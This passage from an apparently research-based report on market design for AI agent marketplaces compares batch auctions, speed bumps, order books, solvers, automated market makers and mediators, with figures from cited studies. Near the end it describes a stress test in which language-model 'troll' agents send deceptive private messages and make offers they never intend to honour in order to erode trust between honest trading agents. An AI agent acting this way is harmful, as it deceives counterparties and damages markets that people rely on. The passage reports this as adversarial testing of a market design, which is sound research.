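The largest distortion was a preference for whichever proposal arrived first. Assistants chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than any other competitive factor they measured. But with contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. A business's place in the search results made little difference to the leading models, so they were favouring early replies.

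The race to reply first in this market came entirely from the assistants' habit of taking the first acceptable offer. The market had no order book and no engine that matched offers by time of arrival, and an assistant could have waited for three proposals and compared them. The habit would reward a business for replying faster over cooking better food or charging less. A different exchange rule would not end the race while each buyer's agent still chose this way.

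The selection rates don't measure how much customers lost, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants' habit of accepting the first proposal helps to explain why longer lists of businesses did harm. An assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first proposal from one of them.

Early offers can also influence prices. In markets where agents post open bids and asks, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer anchored later ones on both sides. Rival sellers have to beat the open offer, which explains their response, but buyers' opening bids also clustered around the first ask even though buyers faced no such constraint.

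### Making agents wait for more offers

A marketplace could hold proposals for a minimum time before an agent may accept one. Suppose one restaurant offers a price of $12 after two seconds and another offers $10 after 20 seconds. If the marketplace delivers both proposals together after 30 seconds, the faster restaurant gains nothing from its speed.

This works only if the agent then compares the offers. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, shown side by side in both orders. Twenty-three models compared the hotels, but the other five, all small, picked the first one listed 88% to 100% of the time. A marketplace that serves such agents would also have to shuffle the offers, because otherwise whoever sets the order would largely decide what they buy.

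Training can also teach an agent to wait. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that faced three buyers with nearly identical opening bids. Before training, the agent pursued the highest bidder, at $10.50, and never learned that another buyer had a far larger budget. After training, it used its first three turns to quote the $34.99 list price to each buyer, one after another. The buyer with the largest budget raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and eventually paid $32.50. The agent captured 84.7% of the available surplus after training, compared with 1.5% before.

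Those are individual transcripts, and neither study imposed a waiting period on a whole marketplace, so we can only guess how much a waiting period would help. It would also delay customers in a hurry, who may be better off getting the $12 meal in two seconds.

### Slow traders in a market of agents

In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether trading in batches protects slow traders who share a market with AI agents. They wrote down their hypotheses and measures before running the simulation, which makes it harder to select flattering results.

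Participants traded contracts on whether particular datasets would come out by day 12, with up to 60 contracts in each simulated world. Ten principals had strong agents and ten had weak agents, which mistook repeated news reports for fresh evidence. Ten slow traders had only private hints and traded in 30% of the steps. Under continuous trading, the agents always acted before the slow traders within a step. Under batch clearing, everyone who traded in a step got the same price.

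Across 40 worlds, slow traders lost an average of 3.4 in continuous trading and gained an average of 9.2 in batches. If news raises the fair price of a contract from 40 cents to 60, agents in continuous trading buy first and drive the price towards 60 cents before a slow buyer can trade. In a batch, the slow buyer pays the same price as the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the slow traders, continuous and batch trading gave the same results.

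They then replaced the agents' programmed beliefs with those of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, which read news items about 180 contracts in six worlds and made daily estimates of the probability of each release. In all six worlds, batches still improved the market's overall score, which rewards accurate prices and penalises wrongly settled contracts. But the slow traders' profit fell by 0.83 ± 0.63.

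Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's more moderate estimates, which meant the agents no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders. If the agents in the example thought the contract was worth only 44 cents, they would push the price to 44 and stop. A slow buyer would lose at most 4 cents, so trading in a batch could save that buyer little.

Chen and colleagues chose every parameter, and the benefit of batches depends on their assumption that agents always go first. They call the Claude runs a pilot. The models made their estimates once, and the simulation replayed those estimates under both rules, so the agents could not adapt to either. More confident agents would probably produce something like the original result again. Before relying on batches to protect slow traders, a designer could measure how far the agents in that market move prices before those traders arrive.

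Trading in batches doesn't remove differences in skill. Principals with the stronger model did better, as in Project Deal. In one of the two settings tested, this held in all six worlds under both trading rules.

### Sealed rounds and rationing

The interval between clearings can be long enough for people as well as agents to take part. Feeding America, the US network of food banks, runs daily rounds of sealed bids. Chen and colleagues, citing the economist Canice Prendergast, note that this lets food banks compete even if they have no staff to watch auctions. But daily rounds would be too slow for an agent that needs computing time the same afternoon.

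When bids tie at the clearing price and there isn't enough to fill them all, the arbiter also has to decide how to divide what is left. In the earlier batch example, two agents wanted 40 and 20 hours but only 30 were left, so rationing in proportion to order size gave them 20 and 10. Rationing by arrival time would make speed matter again, because the faster agent's order would be filled first.

Rationing by lot serves the two bidders in random order. If the larger bidder comes first, it takes all 30 hours. If it comes second, the smaller bidder gets its full 20 and the larger one gets 10. On average they get 20 and 10 hours, the same as under shares. The lot is better for the smaller bidder if its job can't run on less than 20 hours, because an even chance of 20 is then worth more than a certain 10.

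With proportional shares, an agent can gain by inflating its request but not by splitting it among several identities. In a lottery, a bigger request doesn't improve an agent's place in the draw, but entering under ten names gives it ten chances. Since agents can easily create identities, a lottery needs some way to check who is behind each entry.

Drawing lots may also be more efficient. Aldridge cites a result by Leshno that serving a queue in random order can work better than first come, first served, because it reduces the poor matches that fluctuating waiting times cause.

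### Speed bumps

Some exchanges keep the order book but slow it down with a speed bump, a short delay between receiving an order and processing it. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, measured the effect of one in Germany and reviewed two in North America.

| Exchange | Who waits | Delay | Effect on spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | Everyone | 0.35 milliseconds | Fell by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, about 3% |
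| TSX Alpha, Canada | Everyone except traders who pay a fee and meet a minimum order size | Random, 1 to 3 milliseconds | Rose by 0.6 basis points |
| Eurex, Germany (French share options) | Only traders whose orders would trade at once | 3 milliseconds | Quoted spread fell by 15.9%, effective spread by 0.6% |

An equal delay for everyone should not change who wins a race. Khapko and Zoican tested this in a laboratory market in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). According to Le Moign, they found that spending on speed did not change when everyone had to wait, but fell 20% when the delay applied to only one side.

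The improvement at IEX is therefore a little surprising. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found lower trading costs and fewer losses to better-informed traders, with mixed results on how well prices reflected information. IEX became a full stock exchange when the delay took effect, so the delay may not explain all of the improvement. The Canadian result is easier to explain, since fast traders can buy an exemption and regain their speed advantage.

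Eurex's one-sided delay targets sniping by letting a market maker withdraw an outdated offer at once, while a trader who wants to accept it has to wait. Eurex's *Passive Liquidity Protection (PLP)* explains that market makers had been spending heavily to avoid trades at outdated prices, and that some might stop posting in the order book. After Eurex introduced the delay, fast traders became less active there and trading volume fell by 5.1%. Eurex later extended the delay to all its share and index options.

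The 15.9% fall is less impressive than it looks. Effective spreads, which reflect what traders actually paid, barely moved. Spreads also fell by 7.2% on the rival exchange Euronext, which had no delay. Le Moign suggests that traders who moved there increased competition, but something else affecting both exchanges could also have contributed.

These delays are far too short for language-model agents. A one-sided delay would have to last more than three seconds to offset the three-second lead in the batch example. Staff at the US markets regulator, the SEC, count a delay as negligible only if it is under one millisecond, so a US stock exchange could hardly adopt one that long.

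Long delays also make offers less reliable. Opponents warn that a market maker can use the extra time to withdraw whenever a trade looks unfavourable. With a three-second delay, an agent that accepts an hour at $6.51 may often find that the offer has gone. In a model by Aoyagi (2021), a longer delay can also increase fast traders' demand for speed.

Another approach is to hold each participant's messages until the slowest participant could have replied. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) notes that this slows the whole market to the pace of its slowest participant. The paper instead proposes discounting the value of a head start, which delays no one. That may suit computers whose delays come from geography, but it's harder to apply to agents, which can choose how long they think and could pretend to be slow.

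### Do fast traders help slow ones?

Defenders of fast trading argue, with good evidence, that it makes markets cheaper for everybody. Aldridge's survey reports that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative, and that fast traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. If fast market makers narrow the spread from 6 cents to 2, a slow buyer who accepts an open offer pays 2 cents less, however long the buyer took to decide.

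Other evidence suggests the opposite. Le Moign cites a study of Swedish data from 2009 and 2010, in which competition between fast traders widened the average spread by 5% and increased a trade's effect on the price by 23%.

The disagreement arises partly because the same firms use their speed in two ways. Updating its own offers quickly lets a market maker quote a narrow spread safely, but quickly accepting other traders' outdated offers, known as sniping, forces those traders to quote wider spreads. Eurex slowed only the sniping, and the offers on its order book improved, which suggests that an exchange can keep much of the benefit of speed without allowing sniping.

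The argument also holds better for some slow participants than for others. Those who only accept offers gain from narrow spreads and do better than if they stayed out, but those who post offers lose when fast traders accept outdated ones before they can be changed. Averages can hide this difference, as they did after Taiwan's switch to continuous trading.

### Paying for faster answers

An agent's principal can now buy speed for individual requests. Anthropic's *Fast mode* generates text up to 2.5 times as fast from the same model at a higher price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers a similar service. At its launch in February 2026, Anthropic's option cost up to six times the standard rate, or $150 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For the newer Opus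 5.5, it costs $40 per million output tokens.

Suppose an agent takes one second to start writing and then writes 400 tokens at 80 tokens a second, for a total of six seconds. Anthropic says fast mode mostly increases writing speed, so it cuts the five seconds of writing to two and the total to three. On Opus 5.5, the reply costs 1.6 cents, plus 4 cents if the agent reads 5,000 tokens of market data at $8 per million.

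If a data centre fails and 100 hours are still on offer at 9 cents below their new value, being first is worth $9, so it makes sense to spend 5.6 cents to be faster. The rivals' agents will do the same. Once they all pay, they have higher bills and no advantage over each other, as in the arms race between trading firms. The same happens to businesses when their customers' agents accept the first proposal.

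Buying speed this way gives more equal access than a private data line, because the price is public and there is nothing to build. But OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes a separate "Ultrafast" tier that only some organisations can use. The cost is also a larger share of a small trade. For example, 5.6 cents would be more than a sixth of the average x402 payment of 32 cents.

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users bid for priority when a model provider has more requests than it can serve at once. Each bid states how much the user values moving a request from the back of the queue to the front. Providers currently sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers, which can't distinguish slightly impatient users from desperate ones.

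Suppose three users bid 90, 50 and 10 cents for unrelated requests. The auction serves them in that order. First place is worth the full bid, second place half and third place nothing. Without the 90-cent user, the other two would come first and second and get 50 + 5 = 55 cents of value. With that user, they get 25 + 0 = 25 cents. The 90-cent user pays the difference, 30 cents, and can't do better by bidding anything other than what the request is worth to them.

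Harris and colleagues group requests that begin with the same text so that the computer can reuse its work. In their experiments, the auction raised the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% over an order that ignored bids, when each request's value was independent of the others. The average wait for the first token barely changed. Serving requests strictly by bid made the average wait as much as 12 times as long.

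Auctioning places in the queue is a sensible way to put an interactive chat ahead of an overnight job, but it's less suited to agents that want speed to beat one another. An agent that expects to make $9 by sniping can truthfully bid up to $9 for the front of the queue. The auction counts that as $9 of value, although the market maker loses the same amount. The agent pays for delaying other requests, but not for the market maker's loss, which happens in a different market. Only that market's own rules, such as a batch interval much longer than the agents' thinking time, can remove the reason to bid.

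## Combining an arbiter with agents' own offers

Most large markets combine the designs covered so far. Traders write their own offers, and an arbiter prices, matches or enforces them, sometimes only at certain moments. The combinations differ in how much the arbiter decides and in who loses money when something goes wrong.

### Auctions at the start and end of the day

Stock exchanges run an order book for most of the day and hold a batch auction at each end. Euronext's *Trading Manual for the Optiq Trading Platform* (2023) gives the procedure for exchanges in Amsterdam, Paris and four other cities:

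1. Before the market opens, the exchange collects orders without matching them. Each time an order arrives, it publishes the price at which the auction would clear.
2. It freezes the list for a moment and clears it at one price.
3. Unfilled orders move to the order book, where trading continues for most of the day.
4. The exchange collects orders again and holds a closing auction, which normally sets the official closing price.
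5. For a short time afterwards, traders can still trade, but only at the day's last price.

The auction picks the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want 100 shares at up to €7.00 and another 50 at up to €6.80, while sellers offer 80 shares at €6.50 or more and another 40 at €6.90 or more. At €6.80, only 80 shares can trade. At any price from €6.90 to €7.00, 100 shares trade and 20 remain unsold. The auction chooses the price in that range closest to a reference price, usually that of a recent trade. If the reference price is €6.85, the auction clears at €6.90.

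Traders choose their own limits and which part of the day to trade in. The exchange calculates a price only at the start and end of the day, and matches offers in between. A bad closing price affects more people than a bad price in a single trade, because everyone in the auction trades at it and investment funds use it to value their holdings.

Trading has been moving towards the close. In four of Amsterdam's largest shares (Adyen, ASML, Philips and Shell), the closing auction's share of trading was almost 10 percentage points higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the Dutch regulator AFM's *State of the Capital Markets 2025* (2025). The French regulator, the AMF, found that for the 40 companies in France's main share index, the closing auction's share of trading on the main exchange rose from 36% to 53% between 2018 and 2025. Across all venues, the close accounts for about a third of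 trading in these shares.

An earlier analysis by the AMF gives several reasons for the shift toward trading at the close. Brokers have to show that they got their clients a good price, which is easier when everyone gets the same price. Some investors want to avoid high-frequency traders, who are less active at the close. Programs that split up large orders send the pieces where others are already trading, so the shift reinforces itself.

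Index funds add to trading at the close because buying then is a safer way to match their index. If a fund buys a share at 11 a.m. for €100.40 and it closes at €100, the fund falls 40 cents behind the index. *Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation* (2020), a study of 600 European shares, found that the average closing auction in a large company's shares was worth €25 million on a normal day and €51 million on the third Friday of the month, when options expire and some indices change their weights.

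The effect on prices seems small so far. The AFM, using the bank ING as an example, reports that the gap between the last price of the day and the auction price has been stable in recent years. The AMF found no lasting harm to trading or prices except during crises. However, *Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation* found that closing prices differed substantially more from prices in the last few minutes of trading after new European rules took effect in 2018.

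Euronext's auctions also left more than €200 million of orders unmatched on an average day in 2024, about 6% of the volume they traded, according to a company announcement on Mondo Visione. A trader whose order is unmatched at the close has to wait until the next morning and bears the risk of overnight news.

Euronext normally trades shares with fewer than 2,500 trades a year, about ten per trading day, in periodic auctions instead of an order book. The main exceptions are shares in a major index and those for which a market maker has promised to keep quoting prices. An agent marketplace could similarly open an order book for a service only once that service trades often enough or has a committed market maker.

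### Electricity pools

Electricity markets need a more active arbiter, because supply has to match demand at every moment and deliveries share power lines. In an electricity pool, generators offer quantities at prices they choose. A system operator then works out the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in the next hour. A distant hill plant offers up to 150 MWh at $20 per MWh, and a plant in the town offers up to 100 MWh at $50 per MWh. The hill plant would supply all 100 MWh at $20 if the line to the town could carry it, but the line can carry only 60 MWh. The grid operator therefore takes 60 MWh from the hill plant and 40 MWh from the town plant.

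The operator sets the price at each place to the cost of supplying one more MWh there. On the hill, the extra MWh would come from the hill plant, so the price is $20. In the town, it would have to come from the town plant, so the price is $50. Buyers pay $5,000, the hill plant receives $1,200 and the town plant $2,000. The remaining $1,800 is the $30 price difference multiplied by the 60 MWh that crossed the line. The price difference is also what one more MWh of capacity on that line would be worth.

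Buyers and sellers can also sign private contracts alongside the pool. Suppose the hill plant has promised a retailer in the town 60 MWh at $30 per MWh. Both still trade through the pool, and when the town price is $50, the plant refunds the retailer $20 per MWh. The plant earns only the hill price of $20, so the refund leaves it with nothing. It can buy a right to the $30 price difference on the line, which leaves it with 20 − 20 + 30 = $30. The contract moves money between the two parties but doesn't change which plants run, so the operator can still choose the cheapest combination.

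In many US pools the operator calculates prices a day ahead and again every few minutes on the day. Anyone who departs from the day-ahead plan pays for the difference. If the town plant promised 40 MWh and delivers 30, and the operator replaces the missing 10 with power at $90 per MWh, the plant pays $900 of the $2,000 it expected to earn. A retailer whose customers use more than it bought pays the same price for the extra.

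Sellers in the pool can still ask for more than their costs. The town needs at least 40 MWh from the town plant whatever it charges, so the plant could ask for $500 instead of $50. US operators test for this situation and can replace the plant's offer with an estimate of its costs. The arbiter then needs its own information about costs, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought planners could not collect. Estimating costs is feasible for power plants, because engineers know roughly how much fuel the plants burn, but it would be much harder for agents that write research reports.

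### Requests for quotes

Pools and order books need a standard good. When each job is different, or a good trades rarely, a buyer can describe what it wants to several sellers, collect their prices in private and take the best one. This is called a request for quotes and is common in bond trading. Aldridge describes it as a sealed auction that one trader starts. The buyer chooses when to hold it and whom to invite, the sellers set the prices, and the platform only carries messages and records the result.

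Studies that Aldridge summarises found that electronic requests for quotes work even for bonds that seldom trade. But buyers of credit insurance on electronic platforms typically ask only a few dealers, even though they could easily ask more.

One reason is the winner's curse. Suppose a job will cost $100 and each seller independently estimates $80, $100 or $120 with equal probability. A single seller who quotes its estimate is right on average, but when five sellers do so, there is an 87% chance that the lowest quote is $80, and the winner then loses $20. Sellers who understand this add a margin, which grows with the number of rivals. Asking widely also reveals the buyer's plans. A dealer who learns that many others have seen the same request may guess that a large trade is coming and change its price.

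An agent that could ask fifty sellers with almost no effort may therefore do better by asking five. Asking fewer sellers would also relieve the congestion that Shahidi and colleagues expect when messages are so easy to send.

Requests for quotes produce no public price, so an inexperienced buyer can't tell whether an offer is fair. In the US corporate bond market, trading costs fell after a reporting system began to publish the prices of completed trades. A marketplace for agents could also publish the prices of finished jobs, although prices are less informative when jobs differ.

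An arbiter can also choose the winner. In *Agent Exchange*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a central auction modelled on online advertising, where computers bid for each advertising space within a tenth of a second. A user might ask for a business trip costing up to $3,000. Groups of agents would send competing plans, and the exchange would rank them by factors such as cost and chance of success. The researchers have not tested the design. Its weak point is probably the ranking, because if the exchange overrates a plan, the user ends up with a bad trip.

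### Signed intents and solvers

On some blockchain exchanges, a user signs an "intent" stating what to trade and the worst acceptable price. Specialised traders called solvers then compete to fill it, and an auction picks the best bid. Solvers can use their own tokens, a pool on the blockchain or another user's order.

Aldridge reports that Bachu and colleagues measured the gain on two large platforms. On average, users got prices about 4 to 5 basis points better than a pool would have given them, or $4 to $5 on a trade of $10,000. Most of the gain came from larger trades, for which solvers could find more sellers or buyers. For the average x402 payment of 32 cents, the same percentage would be worth less than a fiftieth of a cent.

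Some platforms collect intents and fill them in batches. Suppose one user wants to sell 1,000 tokens and another wants to buy 600, while a pool buys tokens at $0.99 and sells them at $1.01. A solver can match 600 tokens between the two users at $1.00 and sell the other 400 to the pool. Each user gains $6 compared with trading only with the pool.

However, the solver could price the 600 tokens at $1.01 and give the whole $12 to the seller. An auction that measures only the total gain would score both prices the same. To prevent this, Canidio and Henneke designed an auction in which solvers bid on individual trades as well as on whole batches. The auction rejects any batch that leaves a user worse off than the best bid on that user's trade alone.

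If a solver wins and then can't find the tokens at the price it expected, it takes the loss. The user's main risk is setting a careless price limit. Suppose an agent signs an intent to sell 1,000 tokens for at least $900 when they are worth $990. Competing solvers would still bid close to $990, but a lone solver could pay $900. Aldridge names the small number of solvers as the main problem with this design.

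Signed limits are especially useful for AI agents. A limit on each intent works like the budget constraint in Gode and Sunder's experiment, as long as it reflects what the trade is worth to the principal.

### A standing market maker

Solvers and order books both need somebody to take the other side of a trade. In a small market there may be nobody, so some platforms use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. The economist Robin Hanson proposed an influential version for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens.

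Suppose a market has a "yes" contract and a "no" contract, and traders have bought *Y* and *N* of them so far. The program keeps track of a total:

*C* = *b* × ln(*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*))

A trader pays the increase in *C* that the purchase causes. The price of one more "yes" contract is

*e*^(*Y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*))

The two prices always add up to $1. The operator chooses *b*, which determines how far each trade moves the price.

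With *b* = 100 and no trades yet, each contract costs 50 cents and *C* is $69.31. If an agent buys 50 "yes" contracts, *C* rises to $97.41, so the agent pays $28.09, an average of about 56 cents each. The price of "yes" is now 62 cents. If another agent thinks the chance of "yes" is 55%, it can buy "no" contracts until the price of "yes" falls to 55 cents.

The operator can lose money, but only up to a known limit. Suppose traders buy 500 "yes" contracts and no "no" contracts, and the event happens. They paid $431.36 and receive $500, so the operator loses $68.64. Further purchases would bring the loss closer to $69.31 but never past it. The loss can't exceed the starting value of *C*, because traders have paid in *C* minus that value, and *C* is always at least as large as the number of contracts that could win. In general, the maximum loss is *b* × ln(*n*) for a market with *n* possible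 outcomes.

A larger *b* makes trading cheaper but raises the operator's maximum loss. With *b* = 1,000, the same purchase of 50 contracts would move the price only from 50 to 51.2 cents, but the operator could lose up to $693.

The pools on blockchain exchanges use a related formula but put the risk on the depositors who supply the tokens. In a common version, the product of the two token quantities must stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $1,000, which implies a price of $10, and news raises the token's value to $12.10. A fast trader can pay $100 for 9.09 tokens, which are worth $110. The pool's price is then $12.10, and the depositors have $10 less than if they had kept their tokens and dollars. Trading fees may or may not make up for this. Like the market maker in the sniping example, the depositors lose whenever the formula's price is out of date.

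Prediction markets moved away from automated market makers as they grew. Polymarket began with one and now uses an order book that matches orders off the blockchain and settles trades on it. Kalshi, another large prediction market, also runs an order book. According to Aldridge, a subsidised automated market maker is worth its cost when few people are trading, but once there are enough traders, they can quote prices to one another and nobody needs to pay the subsidy.

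A simulation supports the view that a new market should deal with missing counterparties early. In the prediction-market trial described in the section on slow traders, Chen and colleagues replaced one part of the market at a time with an ideal version and measured the change in a score for the whole market. Making it easy to trade added 0.37 to the score when done first and nothing when done last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last, presumably because good information does little for prices if nobody can easily trade on it. Designing the parts together gave a score 79% higher than tuning them separately. All these figures depend on how the simulation represents the market.

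A program of this kind suits contracts and tokens that an operator can create or store. It suits computing hours less well, because an unsold hour can't be saved for later, and it can't price a report that only one client wants.

### A price range set by the platform

Some platforms take over pricing but let sellers adjust the prices. Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan (2021), in *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, tested this in a marketplace where people rent out their vehicles. Owners had been setting their own prices, and about 70% of them changed the price once a month or less. About 65% of vehicles were rented for less than 30% of the time their owners made them available.

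The platform randomly assigned owners to three groups. One group kept full control over prices, one had to accept the platform's price, and one could raise or lower the platform's price by up to 30%. The table compares each of the last two groups with the first.

| Change for the average owner | Platform sets the price | Platform sets the price, owner can adjust it by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +53.2% | Slightly smaller rise |
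| Revenue per hour rented | −26.2% | −12.9% |
| Revenue per mile driven | −36.1% | −23.3% |
| Revenue per rental | −15% | −2.5% |

Many owners disliked the platform's prices, even though their revenue rose by half. Compared with owners who kept control of their prices, those who lost it left the platform at a 30.5% higher rate, offered their vehicles 18.9% less and cancelled 19.8% more bookings. Owners with the 30% range reacted in the same ways, but their reactions were weaker by around half for departures and availability and by about a third for cancellations.

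The platform earns a percentage of revenue and set its prices to raise revenue, but owners also pay for wear, cleaning and dealing with customers. Suppose an owner used to rent out a car for 10 hours at $10 an hour. If revenue rises by 53.2% while the hourly price falls by 26.2%, the car is now rented for about 21 hours at $7.38. An owner whose costs are $4 per rented hour sees profit rise from $60 to $70, while one whose costs are $6 sees it fall from $40 to $29. The platform can't see each owner's costs, but the second owner can raise the price.

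By the end of the experiment, 41.8% of owners with a range had used it to raise their price. The rest left the price alone or lowered it, so the platform's price may have suited many of them. The authors see the adjustments as a way for a platform to learn about costs it can't observe.

Because of these results, the platform introduced the range for everyone in that market instead of taking full control. Filippas and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that this raised vehicle use by 27% and revenue by 11.8%. These gains are smaller than in the experiment, probably because some of the experiment's extra rentals would otherwise have gone to owners in the other groups. Over the next year and a half, owners set prices on average 3% to 6% above the platform's.

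This evidence comes from one platform and one pricing formula, which lowered prices. Fewer owners might have left if the formula had accounted for their costs. *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms*, a theoretical study, found that neither the platform nor the sellers should always set prices. A platform can stop competition from pushing prices too low or leaving them too high, but sellers know their own costs.

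An AI agent acting for an owner could use the range better than most owners do, because it can review the price of every booking. The range also limits the damage from an agent's mistakes. If an agent misreads its instructions, its price can be at most 30% away from the platform's, whereas an agent with full control could rent out the car for a dollar. The platform's own mistakes can still hurt owners, particularly if a fair price lies outside the range.

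### A mediator that agents can choose to use

An arbiter can also leave prices alone and only make sure that both sides deliver. This matters when an agent could take the goods and not pay. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example in game theory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, they get 2 points each. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. If neither does, they get 1 each. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

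The game can also include a mediator that either player may ask to act for them. It cooperates for both players if both ask, and defects for a player that asks alone. A player that delegates gets 2 points if the other also delegates and at least 1 if it doesn't. A player that stays out gets at most 1 against someone who has delegated. Delegating is therefore safe, and two selfish players can get 2 points each.

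In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six language models in four games of this type. The agents proposed the mediator's rules and voted on them. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the models scored 0.07 without a mediator and 0.70 with one. They scored 0.80 with binding contracts, in which agents promised payments that depended on what each did. Results varied greatly by model, and the oldest, GPT-4o, scored only 0.24 with a mediator.

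Those games have no goods or prices. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, put a similar mediator into a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed, so swapping one unit for another left both sides 2 points better off.

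The agents bartered goods for 200 rounds. Each could trade only with 7 to 9 neighbours, and stored goods shrank by a fifth every round. Agents could send private and public messages and remembered how their partners had behaved. They were told to maximise their own points and that they had no obligation to cooperate. An agent could accept an offer, refuse it, or defect by taking the other side's goods and keeping its own.

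Before trading began, the agents voted on a design for the mediator. The mediator could carry out a trade on the proposed terms, split the difference if the two sides had named different quantities, or cancel. For each trade, each agent then chose whether to use it. If both sides used it, neither could defect. The mediator charged nothing, and the agents still negotiated how much of one good to swap for another.

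Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules. They also added "trolls", programs that always defected. There were 4 trolls from round 51, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up almost half the market. The table shows how many points the average ordinary agent earned.

| Rules added to the market | Points in rounds 1–50 (no trolls) | Points in rounds 151–200 (16 trolls) | Total over 200 rounds |
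|---|---|---|---|
| Optional mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links with bad partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None, only messages | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
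| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Earnings were 29% higher in the market with a mediator than in the one with only messages, and it was the only market in which earnings rose each time trolls arrived. Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. None of the other trades ended in defection, which Ng and Shen attribute to agents always having the option of using the mediator. Another possible explanation is that agents dealt directly only with partners they already trusted.

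The gains were not evenly spread. On a scale where 0 means equal earnings, inequality was 0.221 with the mediator and 0.068 with the regulator.

Contracts did much worse here than in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and about 21% of those that came due ended in a breach. The market with contracts completed 2,717 trades, while the market with the mediator completed 8,330. An arbiter that agents can use with a single action may be more useful than a stronger guarantee that takes several steps.

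Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market. They replaced the simple trolls with ones run by a language model and rewrote their instructions six times. In the most damaging version, the trolls sent 1,099 private messages to make honest partners distrust each other. A typical message mentioned a real trade and claimed that the partner was saving its best terms for somebody else, which the recipient couldn't check. The trolls also made 766 attractive offers they never meant to honour. Honest agents traded 28.5% less with one another in rounds 51 to 100, and total earnings fell by 13.3%, but the market kept working.

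These results are promising but weak evidence. Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so some of the differences could be chance. The first version of the language-model trolls appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%, about as much as the most damaging version lowered them. Every attack took place in a market with a mediator, so it is unknown how a market without one would have performed under the same attacks.

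The market with only messages didn't collapse either, even though almost half its members were trolls by the end. The instructions may also have favoured the mediator. They told agents that delegating was their "strongest tool against defection" and gave an example of a sensible mediator design. Agents in a real marketplace might delegate less often.

The mediator can't correct a bad price. If an agent agrees to swap three units for one, the mediator will enforce the swap, and the agent's principal bears the loss. The mediator can guarantee delivery only when it can check the goods. That was easy in the simulation, where units were interchangeable, but a mediator for research reports would need some way to judge their quality.

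### Which combination fits which market

The choice depends mostly on whether the market is thin, the need is urgent and the good is bespoke. A market is thin if an agent often can't find a counterparty, and Euronext's limit of about ten trades a day is a rough guide. A need is urgent if the agent would lose more by waiting for the next auction than it would gain from the better price. A good is bespoke if a buyer can't rank two offers by price alone.

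When deliveries share limited capacity, as on a power line, an operator should schedule them all together, even in a market with many buyers and sellers. When an agent might not deliver, any of these combinations can include an optional mediator or an escrow service.

Combinations for standard goods have the most evidence behind them, because stock exchanges and prediction markets have used them for years. The evidence for bespoke goods comes more from bond markets, one vehicle-rental platform and simulations, so a designer should treat those combinations as starting points to test.

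| Market | Need | Goods | Combination that fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | Urgent | Standard | Order book, with auctions at the start and end of the day | An hour on a common type of chip, needed now |
| Thick | Patient | Standard | Batch auctions, with an interval much longer than agents need to think | Computing time for overnight jobs |
| Thin | Urgent | Standard | Automated market maker with a capped loss for contracts or tokens; a posted price for goods that expire | A contract on whether a dataset will come out this week |
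| Thin | Patient | Standard | One or a few auctions a day, until trade is heavy enough for an order book | Time on a rarely used type of chip |
| Thick | Urgent | Bespoke | Platform price that each seller can adjust within a range | A car or a translator for this afternoon |
| Thick | Patient | Bespoke | Requests for quotes to a handful of sellers, with past prices made public | A market report due next week |
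| Thin | Urgent | Bespoke | Direct bargaining with a signed limit, plus a mediator or escrow for delivery | An urgent repair to unusual software |
| Thin | Patient | Bespoke | Requests for quotes to every qualified seller, plus escrow and an agreed judge of quality | A study that only three agents can write |

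## Making the arbiter trustworthy

All the combinations in the previous section leave some decision to an operator, such as setting a closing price, ranking plans or enforcing a trade. The theory of pricing rules mostly assumes that the operator does what it promised. When people ask for a "trusted" arbiter, they may have any of four failures in mind:

- The arbiter cheats by breaking its own rules for profit.
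- It favours its owner, which may also trade or sell services to traders. Its published rules may even allow this.
- It leaks offers to someone who can profit from them.
- Its code differs from its published rules, perhaps without anyone intending it.

An operator can avoid three of these and still fail on the fourth, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the rest.

### Inventing a bid

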